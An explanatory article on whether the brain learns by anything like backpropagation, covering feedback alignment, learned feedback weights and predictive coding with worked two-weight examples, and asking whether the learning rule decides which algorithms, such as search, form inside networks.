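# Backpropagation, learning in the brain, and whether the learning rule decides which algorithms form

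## Credit assignment, learning rules and search inside a network

Engineers use backpropagation to train nearly all modern artificial neural networks, from image classifiers to chatbots. These networks consist of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that pass numbers to one another through connections. Each connection multiplies the number passing through it by a weight, and training changes the weights until the network does its task well. Animals also learn largely by changing the strength of synapses, the connections between their neurons. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists and computer scientists have disagreed about whether the brain changes its synapses by anything like backpropagation.

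A related dispute concerns which algorithms form inside a network as it learns. Several algorithms can often do the same task, and the learning rule may determine which one a network ends up with. Much of the interest is in search, in which a system considers several courses of action and picks the one that best serves a goal. People plainly do this, and some argue that trained networks will therefore do it too. The strength of that argument depends partly on whether brains and networks learn in similar ways, and partly on whether the learning rule affects which algorithms form.

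### Two weights and one error

Credit assignment means working out how much each connection contributed to an error, to change it in the right direction and by a sensible amount. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child learning to name letters, whose wrong answer may come from faulty synapses in visual, associative and speech areas at once.

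The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two weights in a row. Multiplying the input x by the first weight, w1, gives h, the activity of a hidden neuron (one that is neither input nor output). Multiplying h by the second weight, w2, gives the output y. If x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, then h = 0.5 and y = 1. Suppose the correct answer, called the target, is 2.

Training needs an objective, a quantity to reduce or increase. Here it is half the squared error, ½(y − target)², which engineers call the loss and which starts at 0.5. The gradient has one number per weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It can be estimated by brute force, changing one weight at a time. Raising w2 from 2 to 2.01 raises the output to 1.005 and cuts the loss by about 0.005, so the gradient for w2 is about −0.5. Raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the output to 1.02 and cuts the loss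 by about 0.02, so the gradient for w1 is about −2.

Brute force needs a fresh run of the network for every weight, which is hopeless when there are billions of them. Backpropagation gets all the numbers from one pass forward and one pass back:

- The error at the output is y − target = 1 − 2 = −1.
- The gradient for w2 is that error times the activity that enters w2: −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
- To reach the hidden neuron, the error goes back through w2, which multiplies it: −1 × 2 = −2.
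- The gradient for w1 is the hidden neuron's error times the activity that enters w1: −2 × 1 = −2.

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the loss. Subtract a tenth of each gradient from its weight and w1 becomes 0.7, w2 becomes 2.05, and the output moves from 1 to 1.435. Larger networks follow the same recipe. A hidden neuron's error is the sum of the errors of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and then by the slope of the neuron's own response curve if that curve isn't a straight line. (Whittington and Bogacz define the error as target minus output. That flips every sign in the example and changes nothing else.)

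The gradient for w2 uses only the activity at that connection and the error at the output, but the gradient for w1 also needs the value of w2. A second chain has the same x = 1 and w1 = 0.5, but w2 = −2 and a target of 0. Its output is −1, so its error is again −1. The first connection has the same input, weight and hidden activity as in the original chain, and the same error signal if the network broadcasts the error to every neuron. Yet the gradient for w1 is now −1 × −2 = +2, so w1 should decrease. A local rule, meaning one that uses only information available at the synapse plus at most a few broadcast signals, would make the same change to w1 in both chains and so be wrong in one of them.

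### The objections from biology

Stephen Grossberg's *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020) credits Amari, Werbos and Parker with developing backpropagation between the 1970s and 1980s, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams with popularizing it in their 1986 article. Biological objections soon followed. Grossberg's *Competitive Learning* (1987) compared backpropagation with his own rival theory, adaptive resonance theory. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after co-discovering the structure of DNA, complained in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of the new models were unrealistic in important respects. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* quotes his view from that year that it was "unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation."

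The best-known objection is weight transport, a name that *Learning Without Feedback* traces to Grossberg. In the example, the hidden neuron's error equals the output error times w2, so the path that carries the error back must have the same strength as the path that carried the signal forward. A computer can read w2 from memory, but a neuron has no access to the strength of another neuron's synapses. Because a synapse passes signals only one way, the brain would need a second, backward connection whose strength tracked the forward one. Whittington and Bogacz report that two-way connections between cortical neurons are much more common than chance would predict, but they are not always present, and where they exist, their strengths would still have to match.

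Errors also need a sign. The −1 in the example means "too low", and an overshoot would give a positive number. Neurons communicate by firing spikes, and a firing rate cannot be negative. This seems the easiest objection to answer, since a neuron could signal a negative error by firing below its resting rate, or one group of neurons could signal positive errors and another negative ones. A deeper objection, which Whittington and Bogacz call historically a major criticism, is that no unit in a conventional network represents the error, which a separate program computes. A brain that used backpropagation would have to hold a signed error for each neuron somewhere, in cells or in parts of cells, and deliver it to the right neuron.

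Backpropagation also has a timing problem. It runs forward to produce the output and then backward to distribute the error, and it computes each weight change by multiplying an activity from the forward phase by an error from the backward phase. The chain must therefore store the hidden activity of 0.5 until the output error of −1 arrives, and the input of 1 until the error of −2 reaches the hidden neuron. Each layer has to wait for the layers above it, a constraint that *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* calls "update locking". The paper also notes that in backpropagation the returning error changes weights without affecting the activity of the neurons it passes through. Feedback in the cortex does affect activity. The timing problem is worse in networks with loops, where present activity depends on past activity, because backpropagation through time stores every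 past step and then works backward through them.

These objections all apply to the exact procedure, and a brain might do something close to it by other means. The simplest substitute is a single global signal, carried by a chemical such as dopamine, that marks an outcome as better or worse than expected. Each synapse then adjusts in response to that signal. Whittington and Bogacz point out that learning in such models is slow and does not scale with network size. The conflict between learning well and being easy to implement in a cortex has shaped the field since.

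Grossberg also objects that backpropagation, because it follows the gradient of the network's current errors, can make a network abruptly lose what it learned earlier, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. He says this can happen with any algorithm that updates shared weights from the current batch of data while ignoring past batches. If he is right, this is nearly as strong an objection to the idea that the brain approximates backpropagation as to the idea that it runs it exactly, unless some other mechanism protects old memories.

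The success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, reopened the question. Backpropagation produced systems that recognized images and played board games, and Whittington and Bogacz note that neurons in such networks develop representations similar to those in the corresponding brain areas. Researchers looked again at the feedback connections that run throughout the cortex. In *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues argued that these connections might induce differences in neural activity that synapses could use to approximate the error signals locally.

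Geoffrey Hinton's statements illustrate why it matters whether a claim concerns backpropagation itself or an approximation of it. Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 article, said in a 2017 interview quoted by Grossberg that he didn't think backpropagation was how the brain works. He later co-wrote *Backpropagation and the brain*. The two positions are compatible if the interview concerned the textbook procedure and the later article concerned something that does a similar job.

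The evidence that the brain approximates backpropagation is still mostly circumstantial. Similar representations are weak evidence for a similar learning method, since different methods may produce the same representations. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) cite more direct evidence from recordings in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, where neurons respond to the mismatch between expected and actual stimuli. They reason that if the cortex has error neurons and can change all its synapses, it should make full use of those errors. It may, but a neuron that signals a mismatch isn't necessarily sending each of its targets the specific error that backpropagation would assign to that target.

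### Four things that shape a trained network

What a network learns depends on its objective, its data, its architecture (which units connect to which, and how they respond) and its learning rule. In the two-weight chain, the objective is half the squared error, the data are a single pair of input and target, and the architecture is two multiplications in a row. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two parts of a learning rule. A credit assignment method computes a signal for each weight, and an optimizer turns the signals into weight changes. Backpropagation is a credit assignment method, and the optimizer in the chain was "subtract a tenth of the gradient".

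In the chain, any pair of weights whose product is 2 fits the data perfectly, so there are infinitely many solutions. The learning rule determines which one training reaches, as well as how fast training goes. All three rules below start from w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2.

| Learning rule | Final w1 | Final w2 | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a tiny multiple of the gradient, repeatedly | 0.93 | 2.15 | 2 |
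| Use only the gradient's sign, and move both weights by equal tiny steps | 0.85 | 2.35 | 2 |
| Leave w1 alone and train only w2 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2 |

This kind of preference for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is called an inductive bias. The objective, data and architecture are the same in every row, so the differences come from the learning rule alone. Real experiments seldom isolate the rule so cleanly. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, survey the field and find that architectures have multiplied while the largest systems still learn by backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to hardware, since mainstream chips handle the large, regular matrix operations of backpropagation far better than scattered local updates. As a result, there are few large networks that could show what another rule would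 have produced.

### Algorithms and the circuits that carry them out

The three final chains have different weights, but each doubles its input, so they run the same algorithm on different circuits. An algorithm is the procedure a network computes, and a circuit is the neurons and weights that carry it out.

Two different algorithms can do addition on a clock face, which mathematicians call modular addition, and always give the same answers. For example, nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. One algorithm looks up the answer in a table with 144 entries, one for each pair of hours. The other turns each number into an angle, 270 degrees for nine and 150 for five, adds them to get 420, and subtracts a full turn to leave 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. If the table were missing an entry, the first algorithm would have no answer for that pair of hours, but the second would still work.

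Small networks learn modular addition, and researchers have analyzed many of them. Sager and colleagues found the angle procedure under every learning rule they tried that generalized to unseen sums, although the number of neurons taking part varied widely from rule to rule. In these experiments, the rule changed the circuit but not the algorithm. Networks can still learn different algorithms for the task. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, cites earlier work in which networks solved it by two qualitatively different mechanisms, nicknamed Clock and Pizza. Sager and colleagues attribute such differences to changes in architecture, training settings or random starting point.

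### What counts as search

A search circuit is a learned mechanism that represents candidate actions or plans, evaluates them against a goal and selects among them. It is retargetable if changing only the representation of the goal can make it pursue a different goal.

A route planner meets both criteria. It holds a map, generates possible routes, compares their lengths and returns the shortest. If only the destination changes, from the station to the hospital, the planner finds a new route using the same map and comparison.

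A table of memorized routes to the station does not count as search, even if every route in it is the best one, because it generates no candidates and compares nothing. It has no answer for a destination it doesn't list, but a larger table can fix that. With 100 places in a town, 9,900 entries cover every journey from one place to another, so the table responds correctly to any change of destination, just as the planner does. If a street closes, the planner can find a way round once its map is updated, while the table still gives routes through the closed street. Good performance on familiar problems therefore cannot establish that a network searches. Researchers have to test it on situations that no stored answer covers or, better, find the pattern of activity that represents the goal, change only that pattern, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

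A system can also have search or retargetability without the other. A thermostat is retargetable, since turning the dial gives it a new goal, but it switches the heating on when the room is too cold without comparing plans. A planner whose preference for the station was spread through all of its machinery would search, but nobody could redirect it by changing one part. The strong claim that trained networks will come to contain a general search procedure requires both properties.

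### Two questions that come apart

Whether the brain's learning rule approximates backpropagation is a separate question from whether a network that learned by a different rule would develop a different algorithm. The answer to either could be yes while the answer to the other is no. The two questions are easy to confuse if one assumes that brains and networks that learn the same way will develop the same algorithms.

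Even if neuroscientists established that the cortex computes something very near the gradient, the choice of learning rule might hardly matter, because the task and the architecture might leave only one good algorithm within reach and any competent rule would lead to it. Modular addition looks somewhat like this in the experiments of Sager and colleagues, where even networks trained with a rule that replaces the usual error with a feedback controller's signal learned the angle procedure. If the choice of rule does hardly matter, the resemblance between brain and machine would be a discovery about biology, with no bearing on whether networks learn to search.

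If instead the brain's learning rule is nothing like backpropagation, and different learning rules do lead networks to different algorithms, then the human ability to plan might depend partly on how human synapses change. That ability would then be a poor guide to what networks learn through backpropagation.

Even if the answer to both questions is yes, a gap remains, because "approximates" covers a wide range of learning rules. Sager and colleagues kept the direction of each neuron's learning signal and changed only its size. This mild departure from backpropagation spread the computation across nearly the whole layer, but the network still learned the same algorithm, adding angles. Only experiments can settle whether an algorithm would still form under the rougher approximations a brain might use. Adding angles is also not search, since it involves no goal and no candidate plans. Theory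 hints that rougher rules do differ. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Robertson and Koyejo, according to which feedback alignment has qualitatively different inductive biases from backpropagation. Feedback alignment is a crude solution to the weight transport problem that sends the error back through fixed random weights, and it works surprisingly well.

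## Learning with random feedback connections

Feedback alignment keeps everything in backpropagation except the weights on the return path, which it replaces with fixed random ones. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) found that it matched backpropagation on a range of small tasks, even though a random connection carries no information about what a hidden neuron does to the output.

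### The update equations

Take a network with two hidden layers. The input is x, the hidden activities are h1 and h2, and the matrices W1, W2 and W3 hold the weights into the first hidden layer, the second hidden layer and the output. Let e be the output minus the target, and let δ1 and δ2 be the error signals that reach the two hidden layers. Once a method has produced those signals, the weight changes have the same form whichever method it was:

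- ΔW1 = −η δ1 xᵀ
- ΔW2 = −η δ2 h1ᵀ
- ΔW3 = −η e h2ᵀ

This is the procedure from the two-weight chain, where the step size η was 0.1. The methods differ only in how they compute δ1 and δ2.

| Method | Error signal for hidden layer 2 | Error signal for hidden layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | δ2 = (W3ᵀ e) ⊙ f′(a2) | δ1 = (W2ᵀ δ2) ⊙ f′(a1) |
| Feedback alignment | δ2 = (B2 e) ⊙ f′(a2) | δ1 = (B1 δ2) ⊙ f′(a1) |
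| Direct feedback alignment | δ2 = (B2 e) ⊙ f′(a2) | δ1 = (B1 e) ⊙ f′(a1) |

The raised T marks the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns and corresponds to using the same connections in reverse. B1 and B2 are the fixed random matrices, f′(a) is the slope of each neuron's response curve at its current input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry.

*Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) introduced a version of feedback alignment that sends the output error straight to each hidden layer. In ordinary feedback alignment, the error passes down through every layer in turn. With the direct version, no layer has to wait for the ones above it to finish, so the method removes weight transport and also part of the timing problem.

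### A feedback weight with the wrong sign

The chain of two weights shows how a random feedback connection can become useful. As before, x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 and the target is 2, so the output error is −1 and backpropagation sends the hidden neuron −2. If the random feedback weight is −0.7, feedback alignment instead sends −1 × −0.7 = +0.7, which has the wrong sign, so the rule lowers w1 when it should raise it.

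The weight w2 still gets its correct gradient. If the steps are very small, w1 changes at the rate −0.7E and w2 at the rate w1E, where E is the shortfall 2 − w1w2. Dividing one rate by the other removes E, and it follows that w1² + 1.4w2 never changes. It starts at 0.25 + 2.8 = 3.05, so the weights move along the curve w2 = (3.05 − w1²)/1.4.

| Stage | w1 | w2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
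| Start | 0.500 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| w1 reaches zero | 0 | 2.179 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Loss peaks | −1.008 | 1.452 | −1.464 | 6.0 |
| w2 reaches zero | −1.746 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| End | −2.094 | −0.955 | 2.000 | 0 |

The loss rises for a while, reaching twelve times its starting value. But the bad feedback has pushed w1 below zero, so the hidden neuron's activity is now negative. When the output is too low and the activity coming into w2 is negative, the correct change to w2 is downward, so the ordinary learning of w2 moves it below zero. It then has the same sign as the feedback weight, which has stayed at −0.7 throughout, and lowering w1 now raises the output.

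This curve has only one possible endpoint. Setting w1w2 = 2 gives w1³ − 3.05w1 + 2.8 = 0, whose only real solution is w1 ≈ −2.094.

If w2 is frozen at 2, w1 keeps falling and the loss grows without limit. More generally, Nøkland points out that neither form of feedback alignment improves the loss unless the layers above are learning too, whereas backpropagation can work beneath frozen layers because it uses their weights.

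The second variation starts from w1 = 1.2 and w2 = 2, where the output of 2.4 is too high. The weights settle at w1 = 1.566 and w2 = 1.277, which fits the target perfectly although the feedback weight still has the wrong sign. The drop in w2 corrected the error, while w1 moved the wrong way. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues found a small region of such starting points in their own three-neuron example and noted that starting near zero avoids it (*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, 2014, an earlier version of the 2016 paper).

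### The alignment condition

For a network with many neurons, Lillicrap and colleagues give the condition eᵀWBe > 0 on average, where W holds the weights from the hidden layer to the output. Feedback alignment delivers the error signal Be, while backpropagation would deliver Wᵀe. The condition means that the angle between these two vectors is less than 90 degrees, so a small step along one makes some progress along the other. In the chain, the condition reduces to w2 and the feedback weight having the same sign.

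A random signal with many entries starts at roughly 90 degrees to the correct one, so at first it neither helps nor harms much. In a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, Lillicrap and colleagues saw the angle between the two signals begin near 90 degrees and soon shrink, though never to zero. The loss fell as fast as it did under backpropagation.

Changes to the first layer's weights are proportional to Be, so those weights accumulate information about B. They determine the hidden activity, and changes to the second layer's weights, W, are proportional to that activity. Information about B therefore reaches W through the first layer, without any connection having access to another's strength. To demonstrate this, Lillicrap and colleagues trained the first layer with the second frozen, then the second with the first frozen, then the first again. The first layer's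 learning became effective only in the last phase, after information about B had reached W.

The 2014 version also includes a proof for linear networks with one hidden layer. There, the constant quantity from the chain becomes a relation between matrices, BW + WᵀBᵀ = W0W0ᵀ + C, where W0 holds the first layer's weights and C never changes. If C is zero and the columns of B are linearly independent, the error must go to zero. Starting with all forward weights at zero makes C zero. The proof is narrower than the experiments and doesn't cover the chain above, for which C is −3.05.

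Lillicrap and colleagues found that when the weights start small, the feedback signal comes closer to one built from the pseudoinverse of W (the nearest thing a non-square matrix has to an inverse) than to backpropagation's signal. The pseudoinverse signal approximates Gauss–Newton optimization, which takes the curvature of the loss into account as well as its slope, so feedback alignment may not be a poor copy of backpropagation. It can also succeed without aligning at all, as the chain did when it started from 1.2. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) cites a result that very wide networks can reach zero training error this way while their weights never line up with the feedback.

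### From digits to photographs

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Lillicrap and colleagues measured an average test error over 20 runs of 2.1% for feedback alignment and 2.4% for backpropagation. This is weak evidence that feedback alignment is better, because it comes from one modest network on an easy task. A result more relevant to biology is that feedback alignment still reached 2.4% after they randomly deleted half of the forward and half of the feedback connections, which left a given pair of neurons only a 25% chance of being connected in both directions. A larger network with three hidden layers of 1,500 randomly firing units, in which forward and feedback signals ran at the same time, reached 1.8%.

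Nøkland compared all three methods on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small colour images in 10 or 100 categories. The last two rows are for convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image.

| Task and network | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Direct feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 800 | 1.60% | 1.64% | 1.74% |
| MNIST, 100 hidden layers of 240 | failed to train | failed to train | 3.92% |
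| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 51.7% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

Nøkland attributes backpropagation's failure at 100 layers to the very simple choice of starting weights. This is probably right, since others had trained networks of that depth with better ones. The gap between backpropagation and the other methods on convolutional networks is more serious, although some of it may come from the learning rate, which Nøkland tuned roughly for backpropagation and reused for the other methods.

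The gap widened on harder images. Bartunov and colleagues tried plain feedback alignment in 2018 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and it performed far worse than backpropagation, according to Al Mubasher and Awad. *Align, then memorise* (Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2020) reports that Launay and colleagues used direct feedback alignment to train several modern networks, on tasks ranging from natural language processing to rendering a scene from new viewpoints, with results comparable to those of carefully tuned backpropagation. The paper also says that the method notoriously fails on convolutional networks.

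Their explanation is that direct feedback alignment can recover the true gradient only if the weights of each middle layer move towards a particular product of the random feedback matrices for that layer and the layer below. The weights of an ordinary fully connected layer are free to do this. A convolutional layer, written out as a full matrix, is mostly zeros, with the same few filter values repeated in the remaining entries, so it can't match an arbitrary random matrix. Refinetti and colleagues also caution that alignment isn't the same as good performance, since a network could in principle learn well by a different route from backpropagation's.

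### Letting the feedback weights learn

If the forward weights can't change to match the feedback weights, the feedback weights could adapt instead. John Kolen and Jordan Pollack published a simple way to do this in 1994. At every step, the forward weight and its feedback partner receive the same change, and both also decay slightly towards zero. The change depends only on the activity and error of the two neurons involved. These signals are available at both connections, so neither update requires the other connection's strength. Because the two weights receive the same change, the difference between them is affected only by the decay, which shrinks it. In the chain, w2 and the feedback weight start 2.7 apart. With a decay of 1% per step, the gap is just under 1 after 100 steps and about 0.02 after 500.

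Akrout and colleagues adapted this rule for large networks in 2019 and added a second mechanism, the weight mirror. In a weight mirror, neurons send random noise forward, and the feedback connections adjust according to the correlation between the noise entering a layer and the layer's output. That correlation is proportional to the forward weights, so the feedback weights come to resemble them.

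The weight mirror closed most of the gap with backpropagation on photographs. Al Mubasher and Awad report its ImageNet error as 30.2%, against 30.1% for backpropagation, in ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and 23.4% against 22.9% in the 50-layer version. They also list accuracies of 68.46% and 69.30% for a related method, product feedback alignment, against 69.69% for backpropagation. A simpler method, sign symmetry, copies only the sign of each forward weight to the feedback path. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, says that sign symmetry approaches backpropagation on ImageNet in some cases.

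So the old failure on ImageNet is evidence against fixed random feedback, but little evidence against feedback weights that learn. Learning those weights does make the method somewhat less appealing, because a brain that used fixed random feedback would need no special machinery for the return path, while one that used Kolen and Pollack's rule would need two separate synapses to receive matching changes throughout learning.

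More recent work has examined how much information the feedback needs to carry. Backpropagation gives every neuron in a layer of 512 its own error signal, though a network that sorts images into ten categories has an output error with only ten components. In *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, Hanut and Kadmon (2025) limited the dimension of the feedback by splitting the matrix B into two factors, P and Q. P reduces the incoming error to r numbers, and Q maps those numbers to error signals for the whole layer.

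With fixed random factors, this fails when r is smaller than the number of outputs. In their analysis of a linear network, this happens because the first layer stops learning once the part of the error that gets through the channel is zero, even if the rest is not. Training Q alone, by Kolen and Pollack's method, doesn't help, because P may still be passing on the wrong r numbers. Training P as well, with Oja's rule, fixes the problem. Oja's rule is a local rule that finds the directions in which a signal varies most.

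With both factors learning, a network with four layers of 512 neurons matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 once r reached 10, the number of categories. On subsets of CIFAR-100 with 50, 75 and 100 categories, the r needed for this again equalled the number of categories. The result also held for a vision transformer (an image network built on the architecture behind most chatbots), which in some runs did slightly better than with backpropagation. A convolutional network's accuracy dropped noticeably only under the tightest constraint, which left its narrowest layer with r = 8. Narrowing the layers reduced accuracy a lot, so the networks were using their full width to represent images even though their error signals contained only ten numbers.

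These are small images with at most 100 categories, and the finding may be less useful elsewhere. A language model chooses its next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, usually far more than the width of its layers. If the channel has to be as wide as the number of possible outputs, the savings would be small. Hanut and Kadmon also say that earlier methods with learned feedback struggle to match backpropagation in convolutional networks, which is hard to reconcile with the ResNet figures. Scaling remains a research problem, and *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) is one of the latest papers on it.

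### Which solution the rule reaches

A method can match backpropagation's accuracy and still produce a different network. Starting from the same weights, the chain learns weights of 0.854 and 2.342 when the feedback weight is +0.7, and −2.094 and −0.955 when it is −0.7. Both pairs multiply to 2. The random feedback weight, which is unrelated to the task, helped determine which pair the chain learned.

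Refinetti and colleagues developed a theory of this effect for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" network with random weights. Under direct feedback alignment, learning goes through two phases. First, the student's output weights grow in the direction of the random feedback until the two are perfectly aligned. The first layer then receives the same changes as it would under backpropagation, but the output weights are useless for the task because they only match the random feedback. In the second phase, the output weights move away from the feedback and towards values that fit the teacher, losing some alignment.

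Several sets of weights fit the teacher equally well. For example, if a hidden neuron has an S-shaped response that is symmetric about zero, flipping the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output. Backpropagation can reach any of these solutions, depending on the starting weights, but direct feedback alignment consistently reaches the one closest to the random feedback weights. Refinetti and colleagues call this degeneracy breaking.

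The theory also explains why spare neurons help. A ReLU neuron passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so its signs can't be flipped in this way. Suppose the teacher has two hidden neurons, both with positive output weights. The student can then learn the task only if at least two of its random feedback weights are positive. The chance of that is 1 in 4 if the student has two hidden neurons, and 247 in 256 if it has eight. In the simulations, almost every student with four times as many neurons as its teacher learned perfectly.

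Refinetti and colleagues then looked for the same effect in four-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained several networks from different starting weights but with the same feedback matrices, and compared the final weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs trained by direct feedback alignment scored between 0.5 and 1, while pairs trained by backpropagation never scored above 0.01.

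That is good evidence that this rule has a strong inductive bias of its own, and that the bias comes from the random feedback. It is much weaker evidence about which algorithms form. The equivalent solutions in the theory give the same output for every input and differ only in the signs of some weights, so they are different circuits for the same computation. Two networks trained by backpropagation can likewise have unrelated weights just because they have the same neurons in a different order.

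An experiment by Hanut and Kadmon comes closer to showing a difference in what the neurons compute. Lindsey and colleagues had modelled the path from the eye to the brain with a convolutional network. When a narrow bottleneck followed the "retina", its neurons developed centre-surround responses, in which light at the centre of a neuron's field and light in the surrounding area have opposite effects. Without the bottleneck, they responded to edges at particular angles. Hanut and Kadmon suspected that the cause was the narrow path for errors, because backpropagation sends errors back along the forward path. They kept the forward path wide and narrowed only the feedback, and centre-surround responses appeared. When they kept the bottleneck but gave the retina full error feedback, its neurons detected edges instead.

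The first of those tests used the same forward architecture that otherwise produces edge detectors, so the change in features came from the credit assignment. The result's relevance to real eyes is doubtful. Hanut and Kadmon point out that there is no evidence of error signals travelling from the cortex or thalamus back to the retina, whose response properties neuroscientists generally attribute to learning without an error signal.

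## Predictive coding and networks that settle before they learn

Feedback alignment sends errors to a hidden layer by a different route than backpropagation does, but in both methods the layer's activity stays the same while the errors arrive. In another family of methods, the correct answer first changes activity throughout the network, and the weights change only after that activity has settled. Predictive coding, the best known of these methods, began as a theory of perception. As Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) describe it in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, and the difference between the predicted and actual activity travels upward as an error. Synapses then change to reduce future errors. To train a network to label images, researchers reverse the direction of the predictions,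 so that each layer predicts the next one from image to label.

### Energy, settling and the weight change

A predictive coding network has the layers and weights of an ordinary network, plus a unit for each neuron that holds its prediction error. Let x₀ be the input, x₁ to x_L the later layers, W_l the weights into layer l, and f the neurons' response curve. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, use equations equivalent to these:

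- Prediction error: ε_l = x_l − W_l f(x_{l−1})
- Energy: E = ½ Σ ‖ε_l‖², summed over all layers after the input
- Settling: Δx_l = γ(−ε_l + f′(x_l) ⊙ W_{l+1}ᵀ ε_{l+1})
- Learning: ΔW_l = α ε_l f(x_{l−1})ᵀ

The energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. To learn from an example, the network holds its first layer at the input and its last layer at the target, and leaves the hidden layers free. It then repeats the settling step, which moves each hidden neuron slightly in the direction that lowers the energy. The step's first term moves the neuron towards the value that the previous layer predicts for it, and the second moves it towards a value that would predict the next layer better. Once the activity stops changing, the network updates its weights once, which also lowers the energy. Song and colleagues use γ = 0.1 and allow 128 settling steps, though most of their runs stop at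 around 60.

In the chain with x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 and a target of 2, only the hidden activity h can change. It starts at 0.5, where its own error is zero and the output's error is 2 − 1 = 1. (Errors here are activity minus prediction, so the output error is +1 instead of −1.) With γ = 0.1, h rises to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and eventually settles at 0.9, where the effects of the two errors on h cancel. The errors are then 0.4 and 0.2, and the energy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1. The learning step changes w1 in proportion to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and w2 in proportion to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The corresponding values for backpropagation are 2 and 0.5. Both rules increase both weights, but backpropagation increases w1 four times as much as w2, while predictive coding increases it about twice as much.

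This arrangement answers several of the biological objections. Units inside the network hold the errors, the returning errors affect activity, and each weight change is the product of two quantities available at the synapse. The weight transport problem remains, because the settling step sends errors back through W_{l+1}ᵀ, which uses the forward weights in reverse. Song and colleagues reply that a forward connection and its feedback partner receive the same change, so slow weight decay would make the two converge, as under Kolen and Pollack's rule.

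### When settling gives backpropagation's answer

Whittington and Bogacz reported in 2017 that a predictive coding network can produce nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation. Later papers gave conditions that make the match exact. The table gives the changes to the chain's two weights, without the learning rate.

| How the chain learns | Change to w1 | Change to w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 0.5 |
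| Full settling, output held at 2 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Full settling, output held at 1.01, changes divided by 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.101 |
| Settling with predictions frozen at their forward-pass values | 2 | 0.5 |
| One settling step with γ = 1, w2 changed before it and w1 after it | 2 | 0.5 |

In the row with the output at 1.01, the target is weak. The output moves only a hundredth of the way to the correct answer, so the hidden activity barely changes from its forward-pass value. As the push shrinks towards zero, the weight changes approach exactly a fifth of backpropagation's, so they have the right direction and differ only in size. According to Song and colleagues, the 2017 work relied on a vanishingly small supervision signal like this. In a 2023 paper, Millidge and others named this condition the infinitesimal inference limit and used it to unify predictive coding with several related methods.

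Freezing the predictions while the activity settles makes the errors match backpropagation's exactly, even without a weak target. The predictions and the slopes of the response curves keep their values from the forward pass, so the chain's output error stays at 1 and the hidden error grows until it equals w2 × 1 = 2. Millidge and colleagues extended the equivalence from layered networks to any computation graph, meaning any calculation made of differentiable steps, however they branch. They tested it on tan(√(θx)) + sin(x²), where the errors quickly converged to the true gradients. They also built convolutional and recurrent networks this way and reported performance equivalent to backpropagation's.

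The method in the last row depends on when each weight changes. Song and three co-authors showed in 2020 that a predictive coding network reproduces backpropagation if its activity moves for only the first few steps. In the chain, w2 changes at the start, while the output error is still 1 and the hidden activity still 0.5. One step with γ = 1 then takes h to 2.5 and its error to 2, and w1 changes then. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) notes that this result doesn't need frozen predictions. Each layer must still learn at the right instant. If the chain's activity kept updating with γ = 1, it would swing ever more widely instead of settling.

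### What the match costs

*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021) explains why an ordinary settled network doesn't give the exact gradient. The network's errors obey a backward recursion like backpropagation's, but they start from the output error left after settling and are computed from activities that changed during settling. In the chain, the output error left is 0.2 instead of 1. Strict predictive coding matches backpropagation exactly only if every activity equals its prediction, in which case every error is zero and there is nothing to learn.

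Rosenbaum tested the strict version with a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST. The network learned about as well as it did with backpropagation, although its weight changes did not match the gradient, and it took 31 seconds compared with 8 for backpropagation. With more than 100 small settling steps, the weight changes came close to the gradient in the last two layers but not in the first two. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the loss kept growing.

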